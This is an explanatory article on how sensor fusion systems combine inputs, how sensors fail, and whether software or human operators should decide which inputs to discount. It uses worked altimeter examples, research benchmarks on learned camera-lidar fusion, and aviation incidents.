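# How operators supervise automated sensor fusion and discount unreliable inputs

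## How systems combine sensors and what their supervisors must do

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate of a state, such as position, speed or height. An airliner's navigation computer combines satellite positions with readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers. A ship's bridge system uses radar, compass, speed log and satellite receiver, and a self-driving car uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). An operator, such as a pilot, a watch officer, a plant controller or someone at a remote desk, often supervises the result and can intervene. Part of the operator's job is to notice when a sensor is wrong.

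The supervisor's role was a late addition to the theory of information fusion. Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality*, date the field's first definitions to 1988 and say it grew out of tracking moving objects, largely for military use. The Joint Directors of Laboratories proposed the field's standard model, which is named after them, in the 1980s. According to Beddar-Wiesing and Bieshaar (2020), in *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion*, the model began with three levels, which deal with objects, situations and threats. A later extension added three more, and only the last of these, "user refinement", concerns how a person interacts with the fusion process.

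*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives three reasons to combine sensors. The first is that sensors can complement each other. Radar measures distance better than sideways position and a camera does the reverse, so together they locate a point in both directions. The second is redundancy. When two or more sensors measure the same thing, the system can average out noise and keep working if one fails. The third is that sensors can cooperate to recover something that neither measures alone. For example, a single moving camera cannot determine absolute scale by itself, but it can when combined with an inertial sensor.

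Most systems combine sensors for more than one reason. A wheeled robot may use both satellite positions and a count of wheel turns. The count lets it track its position on a street of tall buildings where the satellite signal fails, and the satellite fix corrects the count after the wheels have slipped. How much a supervisor can check depends on why the sensors were combined. Redundant sensors measure the same thing, so the supervisor can compare their readings. A radar that covers ground the camera cannot see improves coverage, but the supervisor has nothing to check it against.

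### Inverse-variance weighting

The simplest way to fuse redundant readings is a weighted average, in which a sensor's weight is its share of influence on the result. The standard rule gives each sensor a weight in proportion to one over its variance. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the sensor's random error.) For readings x₁, x₂, … with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂, …, the rule is:

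estimate = Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/σᵢ²)

stated standard deviation = √(1 ÷ Σ(1/σᵢ²))

Suppose altimeter A reads 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, and altimeter B reads 1,030 m with a standard deviation of 20 m. One over the variance is 0.01 for A and 0.0025 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0125, gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,030 = 1,006 m. The method is attractive because adding even a mediocre sensor lowers the stated standard deviation, here to √(1/0.0125), or about 8.9 m, compared with 10 m for A alone.

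If B fails and reads 1,300 m while the aircraft is still at about 1,000 m, the estimate moves to 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,300 = 1,060 m. The stated standard deviation stays at 8.9 m because the second formula contains the σ's but no readings. The estimate is now wrong by nearly seven stated standard deviations, and the system's uncertainty does not reveal the error because the model does not include the possibility of a broken altimeter. The same failure in the better instrument would have shifted the estimate four times as far per metre of sensor error.

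Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, show that a bad measurement can make an average less accurate while lowering its stated uncertainty. They simulated measurements of a quantity whose true value was 1, and the standard weighted average gave 1.015 with a stated uncertainty of 0.022. Then they added one outlier, well above the rest, and labelled it as three times more precise than the others. The average rose to 1.166, but the stated uncertainty fell to 0.019 because the calculation counted the outlier as extra information.

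An old correction, the Birge ratio, compares the scatter of the readings with the scatter that their standard deviations predict, and increases the stated uncertainty to match. A pilot shown this uncertainty would see 12 m while both altimeters are healthy and 120 m after B fails. However, the estimate stays at 1,060 m, and the ratio does not identify B as the faulty altimeter. Trassinelli and Maxton prefer to treat every stated uncertainty as a lower bound on the real one, and in their simulation this brought the average back to 1.018. But their simulation had many values that agreed with each other against the outlier, and two altimeters that disagree provide no such majority.

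Moving vehicles need an estimate that is updated over time, and the usual tool is the Kalman filter. It predicts the next state from the last estimate, compares each new measurement with that prediction, and shifts the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The residual is the difference between what a sensor reports and what the rest of the system predicts. In the basic filter, as Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the stated uncertainty again depends on the assumed noise levels and not on the readings. Because each estimate is used to make the next prediction, an error carries over into later estimates. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) gives an example in which outliers abruptly throw off the estimated track, which then stays wrong for some time. Designers therefore add voting among sensors, or gates, which are rules that reject a measurement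 whose residual is too large to be ordinary noise.

### How an input goes wrong

B's failure was obvious. Many faults are subtler, and some are much harder to detect than others. The table lists the main types, using the same pair of altimeters as an example.

| Type of fault | What happens to the altimeters |
|---|---|
| Noise | B's readings scatter far more widely than its rated 20 m |
| Bias | B reads 50 m too high, constantly |
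| Slow drift | B's error grows by 1 m a minute |
| Frozen value | B stays at 1,000 m while the aircraft climbs |
| Spike | B jumps to 1,300 m for a moment and comes back |
| Dropout | B sends nothing |
| Stale data | B sends a correct height from several seconds ago |
| Deliberate falsification | Someone feeds in a false height that looks plausible |
| Common-cause fault | A and B both read 80 m too high, for the same reason |

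Dropout is easy to detect because the reading is missing. *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on faulty sensors in smart homes, separates such "fail-stop" faults from those in which the sensor keeps producing data but the data are wrong. Its definition of a stuck sensor includes cases where the frozen value lies inside the normal range, so someone watching a dial may not notice the fault. For example, an altimeter frozen at 1,000 m reads correctly while the aircraft stays at that altitude.

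*Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) describes drift as a gradual change in a sensor's output and bias as a consistent offset, and notes that an offset may result from earlier drift. The size of the error matters more here than whether it is called drift or bias. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) cites aerospace literature in which constant biases range from 1.2 to 60 per cent of the nominal value. At 1,000 m, that is an error of between 12 m and 600 m. Nobody could distinguish a 12 m error from altimeter A's ordinary noise on a single reading.

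Stale measurements can cause errors even if they were accurate when taken. Gammelli and colleagues describe satellite positions that reach a vehicle's filter 300 milliseconds late. If the filter treats them as current, a car moving at 30 m per second appears 9 m behind its real position. The remedy is to stamp each measurement with the time the sensor took it and apply it to the estimate for that moment.

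In the last two rows of the table, comparing the sensors does not reveal the error. If both altimeters read 80 m too high, A shows 1,080 m and B shows 1,110 m. The estimate is 1,086 m, but the stated standard deviation is still 8.9 m and the gap between the instruments is still 30 m, the same as when both worked correctly. A crew can cause this by setting the wrong air pressure on two barometric altimeters. Other shared causes include a common clock, a common mounting, vibration, and software that processes both signals. The weighting formula assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, so when they share a cause, the system also counts one piece of evidence twice and understates the uncertainty.

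Deliberate falsification differs from the other kinds of error because someone chooses the error. Satellite navigation can be attacked by jamming, which blocks the signals, or by spoofing, which replaces them with false ones that a receiver accepts. Operators usually see jamming as a dropout, but they may see no sign of spoofing, and one false signal may corrupt every receiver on board.

These types describe symptoms, whereas *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, embedded software, and interacting combinations of these. It also follows the safety standard for road vehicles in separating permanent, intermittent and transient faults. The two ways of sorting do not match one to one. Heat can bend a component or slowly shift its calibration, and a camera image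 may degrade because of temporary low sun or a permanently cracked lens. So an operator who has found the bad input still does not know whether it is safe to use again when the image clears.

### The operator's four tasks

The supervisor of a sensor fusion system must notice when something is wrong, identify which input is responsible, discount that input (give it less weight or exclude it), and check the result against an independent source.

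Fusion makes a faulty input harder to notice. An operator who sees only the fused estimate sees a height of 1,060 m, which is plausible. The cues to a fault are a gap between two instruments, a residual that keeps the same sign, or a position that does not match the view from the window.

Possenti and colleagues point out that a fusion method can tolerate a degraded sensor without identifying it. Borhani and colleagues similarly criticize earlier fault detectors, several of which could report that a home had a faulty sensor but not which one. Their own method hides one sensor at a time, reconstructs its readings from the others, and compares the reconstruction with the actual readings. When a sensor fails this test, the program masks it from then on and keeps checking for others, since one fault can hide another. An operator can do something similar by covering an instrument and working out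 what it should show. But even the program needs minutes to locate a fault, and a crew may not have that long.

If the operator drops B, the estimate returns to 1,000 m, which removes the 60 m error, and the stated standard deviation rises only from 8.9 m to 10 m. If the operator drops A by mistake, the estimate becomes 1,300 m and the error grows from 60 m to 300 m. A misidentified fault can therefore be worse than an unnoticed one, and anyone arguing for giving operators more control has to account for this.

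The fourth task is therefore confirmation, which needs a source that does not share the suspected cause of the error. A second barometric altimeter with the same pressure setting cannot confirm that the setting is correct. A radio altimeter, which times an echo from the ground, can do so if the crew knows the height of the terrain below. To determine which of the four tasks failed, investigators depend on an audit log, a time-stamped record of inputs, weights, rejections, outputs, displays and operator actions.

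### Reliance, trust calibration and automation bias

Whether operators carry out these tasks depends partly on their attitude to the machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the automation reports, however much the person claims to trust it. A pilot may follow a display they distrust because there is no time to do otherwise, or praise a display but still check it every few minutes.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. Lee and See codified the idea in what became the most cited work on trust in automation. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) distinguishes the belief that a system is trustworthy from its actual trustworthiness. According to the paper, people who have not yet watched a machine at work commonly assume it is perfect, and their trust drops quickly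 once they see it make a mistake. If that holds for sensor systems, the same operator may start with too much trust and end with too little. The paper is theoretical and concerns automated coworkers, so it is more useful for its vocabulary than as evidence about cockpits or ships' bridges.

An operator's trust may closely match a system's average reliability and still be badly wrong while a sensor is faulty. During an hour in which an altimeter has failed, for example, the operator needs an estimate of the system's current reliability.

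Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output as a substitute for one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error: missing a fault because no alarm sounded, and following a wrong output although other instruments contradict it. A biased operator fails to look for contrary evidence or gives it too little weight. High reliance alone is not automation bias, since it is sensible to rely on a system that is nearly always right.

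### Who should decide which input to believe

The first of three answers is that the system should decide how much to trust each sensor. Gammelli and colleagues describe a vehicle in a storm whose camera measurements keep failing a consistency check while the radar's pass. The system raises its estimate of the camera's noise, relies more on the radar, and restores the camera's weight when the rain stops. No person could adjust the weights that smoothly or do it many times a second. However, the method works only when a fault leaves a visible residual, and the two altimeters that both read 80 m too high leave none.

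The second view is that the operator should decide, with the separate inputs displayed. An operator who sees readings of 1,000 m and 1,300 m side by side can tell that the altimeters disagree, which the single combined figure of 1,060 m doesn't show. The operator may also know things that no sensor measures, such as a warning of jamming in the area or a repair to altimeter B the day before. However, deciding takes the operator's time and attention, and the operator may drop the wrong altimeter.

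The third view keeps the operator in charge but has the system supply a confidence display, which shows how likely its output or one of its inputs is to be right. The display's usefulness depends on how the system calculates confidence. In the altimeter example, the same readings after the failure give an uncertainty of 8.9 m with the standard formula and 120 m with the Birge correction. The first figure would falsely reassure the operator, while the second would warn of a problem without identifying which altimeter to drop.

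## The case for letting the system decide which sensors to trust

Many engineers who build control and navigation systems think software should choose between sensors, partly because it can check them more often than a person can. A navigation computer can compare every pair of readings ten times a second for a whole flight, and it applies the same rule in the last hour as in the first. A pilot who looks at the altimeters every few minutes will miss most short spikes, and may look less often towards the end of a long night.

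Engineers can also test a fixed rule before anyone relies on it. They replay recorded faults, add simulated ones, and count how many faults the rule catches and how many healthy readings it rejects. They can test a watch officer in a simulator too, but with dozens of faults rather than millions, and the result may not apply to other officers. An operator may also drop the wrong altimeter, which is worse than dropping neither. The strength of this argument depends on the method, since every method misses some kinds of fault.

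### Voting

With three altimeters, the simplest method is to take the middle value. If they read 1,000, 1,004 and 1,300 m, the output is 1,004 m, whereas a plain average would give 1,101 m. As long as only one altimeter is faulty, the middle value always lies within the range of the two healthy readings, however large the third's error. The method needs no threshold and no estimate of each sensor's noise. When all three altimeters are healthy, it is slightly less precise than averaging. If each has a standard deviation of 10 m, the middle value has a standard deviation of 6.7 m, compared with 5.8 m for the average.

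Voting among three sensors fails when two go wrong together. Suppose two of three altimeters freeze at 1,000 m while the aircraft climbs to 1,300 m. The middle value is 1,000 m, so a monitor that flags sensors far from the middle value will flag the only working one. Similarly, two frozen angle-of-attack sensors outvoted a sound one on the Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008. A fourth or fifth altimeter of the same model in the same place may freeze with the others. Designers who worry about common-cause faults therefore vary the make, mounting or physical principle of the sensors, which costs more than adding copies.

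### Residual gates

Two altimeters have no middle value, but software can still test whether they disagree by more than noise would explain. If the errors of altimeters A and B are independent, the variance of the difference between their readings is the sum of their own variances, 10² + 20² = 500, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 m. The gate squares the observed difference and divides it by 500. For readings of 1,000 and 1,300 m:

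(1,300 − 1,000)² ÷ 500 = 90,000 ÷ 500 = 180

If both altimeters are healthy and their noise follows a normal distribution, this ratio stays below 6.63 in 99 per cent of comparisons. A ratio of 180 leaves no real doubt that something is broken. However, the squared difference is the same whichever altimeter is wrong, so comparing two sensors can show that they conflict but not which one is faulty.

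A third source can show which altimeter is wrong. Suppose altimeter C is as precise as A and reads 1,004 m. The ratio for A and C is 4² ÷ 200 = 0.08, and the ratio for B and C is 296² ÷ 500 = 175. B fails both comparisons while A and C agree, so the software can drop B. In a Kalman filter, the prediction carried forward from earlier estimates can serve as the extra source, so a gate can reject a sudden spike even in a vehicle with only one sensor of that type.

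The gate lets small errors through because it passes any difference below √(6.63 × 500), or about 58 m. If B is wrong by 57 m, the combined estimate moves by 11 m, because B has a weight of 0.2. If A is wrong by the same amount, the estimate moves by 46 m, which is five times the stated standard deviation of 8.9 m. An altimeter that drifts by 1 m a minute would typically take nearly an hour to reach the limit. Averaging the difference over 25 comparisons reduces its standard deviation to 4.5 m and the limit to about 12 m, provided the noise is independent from one reading to the next.

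Tightening the gate catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. A 99 per cent limit rejects one healthy comparison in a hundred, or six a minute at ten comparisons a second. A limit of five standard deviations, about 112 m, would cut false alarms to roughly one every two days, but it would let through errors almost twice as large.

A gate that depends on the filter's own prediction can also fail when a sensor drifts, because the drift can pull the estimate along a little at a time until the prediction agrees with the faulty sensor. A healthy sensor then produces the large residual, and the gate rejects it. Faults can also follow patterns the designers did not foresee, like the repeated spikes that upset Qantas flight 72 in 2008.

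### How satellite receivers check themselves

A satellite receiver can run a similar test within a single instrument. It solves for four unknowns (three coordinates and its clock error), and each satellite supplies one equation. Four satellites give an exact solution even if one of the signals is wrong, so the receiver can't detect the error. With five, the receiver finds the position that fits best and adds up the squared residuals. If the sum is too large to be ordinary noise, at least one signal is bad. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM.

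With five satellites, a receiver can detect a fault but can't tell which satellite is faulty, because whichever one it leaves out, the remaining four fit exactly. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and check whether the other five are consistent. Only the group without the faulty satellite will be, so the receiver can exclude that satellite and continue operating.

The test works better in some satellite geometries than in others, because a faulty satellite in one part of the sky may shift the calculated position a long way while adding little to the residuals. Aviation receivers therefore calculate a protection level, a radius that should contain the true position even if the test has missed a fault. If the radius exceeds the limit for that phase of flight (0.3 nautical miles, or about 556 m, for a basic instrument approach), the receiver warns the crew. The receiver can thus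 report when its check is too weak to rely on, which a simple voter cannot do. However, the usual version of the test assumes one faulty satellite at a time. If someone replaces all the signals with a consistent false set, the residuals around the false position are small and the test passes.

### Fusion learned from data

Voting and gates compare numbers that describe the same quantity. Designers of driving systems can't directly subtract a lidar point cloud from a camera image, so they train neural networks to combine the two. Increasingly, they also train the networks to estimate how much to rely on each input.

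A fusion system that loses a sensor can perform far worse than a system that never had it. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from six cameras and a lidar. It used mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects in the right place and penalises false detections. BEVFusion, a well-known system that converts both inputs into one overhead map, scored 68.5 with everything working. With the lidar data deleted, it scored 0.2, although all six cameras still worked. DETR3D, an older detector that uses only cameras, scored 34.9 on the same data. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes the same weakness in shared-map systems generally and adds a module to handle a missing or corrupted input.

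Park and colleagues' own system, MoME, keeps the inputs separable by using three decoders, the parts of the network that turn sensor data into detected objects. One uses only the cameras, one uses only the lidar, and one uses both. For each candidate object, a router examines the camera and lidar data around that spot and picks a decoder. To train the router, they deleted the camera data in a third of the examples and the lidar data in another third, and rewarded it for choosing a decoder that did not need the missing sensor.

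MoME scored 71.2 with both lidar and cameras, 42.5 without lidar and 63.6 without cameras. It also handled partial faults that were not in its training data. When the lidar covered only the 120 degrees ahead, MoME scored 50.6 and BEVFusion 22.0. Across the failures, the system kept an average of 80.5 per cent of its normal score when the router used only the area around each object, compared with 74 per cent when it used the whole scene.

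In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) use the same three-way choice but add a summary of the scene's overall conditions, such as weather and light, which they match to written descriptions during training. They report the best results among the systems they compared in snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. On clean data, SARFusion has a slight advantage at most. It scored 71.1 on the nuScenes validation scenes, against 70.4 for the best rival listed, but the list omits MoME, which scored 71.2.

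Much of this work involves training with sensors randomly deleted. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a system trained this way kept 85 per cent of its average precision without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. MoME's scores work out at 89 and 60 per cent, though the two tests may differ in their details. *MambaFusion* says its system remains functional after such a loss and preserves "essential safety margins". That seems generous for a detector that has lost a third of its score, and a benchmark score cannot show whether a car could still drive safely.

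A deleted sensor is also an easy case, because the gap in the data is obvious. Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026), in *UP-Fuse*, deal with cameras that still deliver images, but bad ones. During training they pass each image and a damaged copy through the same network and measure how far the internal representation moves. A small second network learns to predict this movement from the damaged copy alone. The larger the predicted movement d, the less the camera counts, according to the rule

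camera weight = exp(−d)

so a movement of 0 leaves the weight at 1, and a movement of 3 cuts it to 0.05. The system applies this separately to each part of the view, so glare in one corner need not discount the whole image.

In these tests, each system labeled every lidar point with its type of object. UP-Fuse scored 80.7 with both sensors and 73.7 with the cameras removed, 1.2 points below a version built for lidar alone. Three rival systems scored 4.2 to 5.0 points below their own lidar-only versions, even though Mohan and colleagues had retrained them with the same camera failures. After training on daytime scenes, the rivals scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below lidar alone at night, while UP-Fuse matched it. The night test used only 15 scenes. More fundamentally, UP-Fuse cannot discount a failing lidar, because it calculates an uncertainty only for the camera and adds the lidar data at full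 strength.

Even a well-judged discount discards useful information that the faulty input still contains. *ReSUL* (Wang and Qin, 2026) therefore adds the option of repair. The system combines an ordinary camera with a thermal one and generates several candidate interpretations of the scene. One uses both inputs as they are, others leave one input out, and another realigns the thermal image first. A router estimates how much each candidate would reduce the error in each region and mixes them accordingly. When Wang and Qin displaced the thermal image by 16 per cent of its width and 8 per cent of its height, ReSUL scored 54.6 per cent for overlap with the correct regions, compared with 47.4 per cent for the best competing system and 37.8 per cent for a reference system trained only on clean data. A gate could not have achieved this, since it can only accept or reject an input. However, all the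 faults were synthetic, and Wang and Qin name recorded sensor faults and slow calibration drift as the next tests.

Some methods offer a guarantee instead of a benchmark score. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCORE*, calculate how far a drone should stay from obstacles in caves and collapsed buildings. They compare past distance estimates with the true distances and set a margin that would have been wide enough in 90 per cent of cases. The margin grows when the lidar receives fewer echoes, and the method ignores a sensor wherever it detects nothing. This comes closest to what engineers mean by testing the weights in advance. The guarantee holds only if the flight resembles the calibration data, and it does not cover obstacles that no sensor has detected. Deliberate interference makes the flight unlike the calibration data. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar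 Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems and conclude that fusion alone does not guarantee robustness against such interference.

### Whether an operator could read the learned weights

A supervisor might hope to see when a learned system has discounted a sensor. Park and colleagues counted how often MoME's router selected each decoder, and these counts give some idea of what a display of the weights would show.

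| Condition | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 0% | 6% | 71.2 |
| Lidar lost | 8% | 0% | 92% | 42.5 |
| Cameras lost | 0% | 100% | 0% | 63.6 |
| Lidar sees only 120° | 38% | 0% | 62% | 50.6 |
| Mud on cameras | 81% | 15% | 4% | 65.6 |
| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% | 67.9 |
| Night | 99% | 0% | 1% | 43.0 |

An operator could easily recognise the loss of a sensor from these figures, but not fog or night, which look slightly more normal than normal driving does. That may be appropriate for fog, where the score fell by only three points, but at night the score was far lower. The night scenes are a separate, smaller set in which every system did badly, so darkness may not explain the whole difference. The router was probably still right to use both sensors at night, because lidar alone or cameras alone did worse. But its choice indicates only which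 option is best, and the best option may still be poor. Inverse-variance weights have the same limitation, since they stay at 0.8 and 0.2 if the noise in both altimeters doubles.

Estimating each sensor's reliability separately would avoid this problem if the estimates were accurate. In UP-Fuse, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of a camera fault was 0.96 when the camera dropped out, which an operator would notice anyway, but 0.73 in fog, 0.69 after a change in brightness and 0.64 after a change in colour.

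ReSUL's maps of its weights can be mistaken for a diagnosis of which sensor is at fault. Wang and Qin found that, for the ordinary camera, the underlying scores identified only 30 per cent of the regions where dropping the input would help, but 88 per cent of those where keeping it would help. A version trained without the direct estimate of benefit identified 48 per cent of the regions where dropping the camera would help, but produced worse final results. Training that improves the combined output can evidently make the scores less useful to a person who wants to know which sensor to distrust.

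Operators and programs also cannot safely compare the confidence that separate networks assign to their own outputs. When Park and colleagues replaced the router with a rule that took the answer from the decoder with the highest confidence, the score in normal conditions fell to 33.4. Each network had its own confidence scale, so one network's wrong answer could be rated higher than another's right answer.

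Designers can build a more readable score by hand. Hariri and Fischer (2026), in *Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems*, do so for experimental computing hardware whose physical behaviour is noisy and drifts. They rate each output from 0 to 1 on four qualities and combine the ratings with weights that add up to 1:

trust = α × confidence + β × (1 − noise) + γ × (1 − drift) + δ × freshness

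The system accepts outputs with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends doubtful cases to a second stage, which checks whether sources disagree before combining them. An output with a missing rating goes to the second stage whatever its score. In simulation, the system accepted 5.0 per cent of unsafe outputs, down from about 61.5 per cent.

A person can see which of the four ratings is low, which is an advantage over a learned weight. But the total can still mislead, because three good ratings can offset a bad one. With equal weights, a fresh output with a confidence of 0.9, noise of 0.1 and a severe drift of 0.8 still scores 0.75. Nobody has shown from these simulations that the score would work for cameras or altimeters, but the principle carries over easily enough.

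### When a corroboration rule loses a source

Alarm and surveillance systems often decide by counting. They may raise an alarm only when, say, five of six sources support it, which protects against any single faulty sensor. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, examines what such rules do to the age of the evidence. A decision that needs several sources has to wait for the slowest of those it needs, so its evidence is as old as the oldest report required. For n identical sources that each report every P seconds after a processing delay of d, a rule that requires k of them gives an average age of

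d + P × k ÷ (n + 1)

If six sources each report every 10 seconds with a 1-second delay, a decision that needs a report from any one of them uses evidence that is 2.4 seconds old on average. If the decision needs reports from all six, the oldest is 9.6 seconds old on average.

Monzon Baeza simulated the approach to a port with six unequal sources: a radar, a daylight camera, an infrared camera, underwater microphones, a drone and AIS, the radio system through which ships report their own positions. Evidence counted as too old after 6.49 seconds, the time a boat at 30 knots takes to cover 100 m. Under a five-of-six rule, the average age was 4.2 seconds, and 14 per cent of decisions relied on evidence that was too old.

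When a source fails, the rule still requires five reports, now from the five remaining sources. Losing the daylight camera raised the average age to 7.1 seconds and the share of late decisions to 62 per cent. Losing AIS, the slowest source, raised them only to 5.2 seconds and 31 per cent. The camera's larger effect is surprising at first, because the two cameras together had determined the age of only 2.1 per cent of decisions.

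Of the six sources, only AIS (45 per cent of the time) and the drone (31 per cent) can be more than 6.49 seconds old. While all six work, the five-of-six rule can be met without one late source, so a decision is late only when both are late, which happens 14 per cent of the time (0.45 × 0.31). If a camera fails, the rule requires all five remaining sources, so a decision is late whenever either AIS or the drone is late. If AIS fails, only the drone can cause a delay. Requiring all six sources would be worse, because the alarm could never sound after any source failed.

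On the same figures, late decisions would return to 14 per cent if the rule were relaxed to four of the remaining five sources after the camera was lost. Corroboration would be weaker, and false alarms would probably increase. Engineers who want the system to decide therefore also have to write fallback rules in advance for each source that might fail. The scenario is simulated and Monzon Baeza chose several of its reporting intervals, so the exact percentages matter less than the mechanism.

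### Removing the sensors that disagree

Tesla instead removed sensors that might contradict its cameras. In May 2021 the company stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had argued on Twitter that April that when radar and vision disagree, vision is much more precise, so concentrating on vision is better than fusing the two. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, described radar errors at a computer vision conference that June. Radar repeatedly lost and regained track of a car that was braking hard, and it could mistake an overhead bridge for a stationary obstacle, which made the Tesla brake unnecessarily. In August 2025 Musk wrote that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention".

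Experiments support part of this argument. A fused system with one bad input can do worse than a single good sensor, as BEVFusion did without its lidar. Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, calls this a recurring failure and puts the losses in leading systems at 5 to 16 points. But the experiments give less support for keeping cameras over other sensors. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes test scenes, camera-only detectors scored 36 to 42, lidar-only detectors 53 to 66, and SARFusion, which uses both, 72.5. The camera-only detectors are several years old, and Tesla trains its software on far more driving data, so the gap does not measure how well Tesla's software detects objects.

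Critics of the camera-only approach reply that a conflict between sensors is useful information. When radar and cameras disagree, a car may be unable to determine which is wrong, but it can slow down or alert the driver. A camera-only car can compare overlapping cameras, but low sun, fog or darkness can affect them all at once. The cameras may then agree on a wrong picture, with no radar reading to reveal the error. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The opening of an investigation does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

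A car that brakes whenever its sensors conflict will sometimes brake for a bridge and risk a collision from behind. This approach also assumes that the sensors cover the same area. In Kim and Kim's simulations, a lidar and a thermal camera both returned a reading for the same small cell of space in only 0.5 to 5 per cent of the assessed zone, so the rest of the zone had no pair of readings to compare.

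## The case for showing operators the separate inputs

When sensors conflict, a person can sometimes tell which one is wrong even if the software can't, but only if the display shows the conflict. A fused height of 1,060 m hides it, because the altimeters that read 1,000 m and 1,300 m produce the same figure as two that both read 1,060 m. In *Human Factors and Data Fusion as Part of Control Systems Resilience*, Gertman (2009) similarly argues that fusion in control rooms can obscure important readings instead of clarifying them, depending on how designers combine the data.

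Operators can know things the sensors don't measure, such as a recent repair, and this knowledge can greatly change the odds that a particular input is wrong. Suppose that two altimeters, A and B, each normally fail on one flight in 10,000, but a mechanic refitted B yesterday, and one such job in 500 leaves the instrument faulty. If the two now disagree by 300 m, the readings alone would give even odds on which is faulty. Given the repair, B is 20 times as likely as A to be the faulty one (1/500 ÷ 1/10,000), a probability of about 95 per cent. Similarly, a pilot who sees ice on the wings has a reason to doubt the airspeed reading, and a watch officer near an armed conflict has a reason to doubt a satellite position even before it looks wrong.

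People don't always detect problems by applying a threshold, as a gate does. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) reviewed incidents from a variety of natural settings to test an older theory that people accumulate discrepancies until they reach a threshold. The theory did not fit the incidents, partly because the cues could be subtle and depend on context. This kind of review can show how people detect problems, but it can't measure how often they miss them.

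Those misses are one reason control engineers prefer automatic diagnosis. According to Bijsterbosch's *Ecological Interface Design* (2015), designers who favour human diagnosis reply that the software's model of the system works well only for faults its developers anticipated. They add that operators who leave everything to the software lose the understanding they need to step in when it fails. Engineers could feed maintenance records and jamming warnings into the software too, but someone has to think of each one in advance.

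### What each part of the display is for

The simplest element is a display that shows every height reading side by side, in the same units and labeled by source. A person who sees the readings together may still judge them poorly, for example by giving two readings equal weight when one is far more precise.

Trend traces show operators how each input has changed over time. If altimeter B drifts by 1 m a minute, the gap between A and B after half an hour is 30 m, which ordinary noise in their readings could explain. A trace would show the gap widening steadily, which noise would not cause. A trace can also reveal a frozen sensor while its value is still correct. Altimeter A's readings normally scatter by about 10 m, so a perfectly flat line is suspicious even in level flight.

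The display should also show the age of each reading, counted from when the sensor took it. If the display counts from when the message arrived, a delayed position will look newer than it is. Neither count helps when a sensor keeps sending an old value with a new time stamp.

A disagreement alert saves the operator from having to watch for differences between readings. The designer chooses how large a difference must be, and how long it must last, to trigger the alert. On the Boeing 737, a warning appears when the altitudes displayed to the two pilots differ by more than 200 feet (61 m) for more than five seconds, so a brief spike doesn't set it off. Such an alert works like a gate, except that it informs a person instead of rejecting a sensor, and it misses the same kinds of faults. With only two sources, it should identify the quantity that differs without indicating which source is at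 fault.

Tighter limits also have a drawback here. *Fault management in supervisory control* reports two experiments on how people diagnose disturbances, in which false alarms changed how often participants checked each subsystem and made them take longer to solve problems.

Operators can check the main display against a standby instrument. The standby is most useful when it has its own sensor, power supply and screen, so that no single fault can affect both. But operators have trouble switching to a backup when their usual instrument fails. In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) used a simulated control panel to examine whether training is part of the cause. Practice makes the use of familiar instruments automatic, which can make it harder to switch quickly. Crews who are expected to use a standby altimeter in an emergency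 probably need to practise without the main one.

### What happens when the operator excludes a source

An operator who has identified a bad source needs a control to exclude it or to select another, but one sensor often serves several functions. Altimeter B might supply the first officer's display, the autopilot, the ground-proximity warning, and the transponder that reports the aircraft's height to air traffic control. If B is faulty and the selector changes only the display, the crew sees two matching heights and no alert while the autopilot still uses B. The exclusion has then hidden the fault from the crew without removing its effect on the aircraft's flight.

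In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam after its left radio altimeter wrongly showed −8 feet. The autopilot in use took its height from the working right altimeter, but the automatic throttle used the left one and reduced the engines to idle, as it normally would just before touchdown. The pilots could see the wrong reading, but their manuals did not explain that the throttle depended on it.

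A control for excluding a source should list every function that uses it and show whether each has switched to another source, still uses the excluded one, or has stopped working. Pilots who turn off satellite navigation in flight need the same list. Keeping the excluded reading visible but greyed out also gives operators a chance to notice that they dropped the wrong altimeter, or to see whether a faulty one has recovered.

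### Ecological interface design

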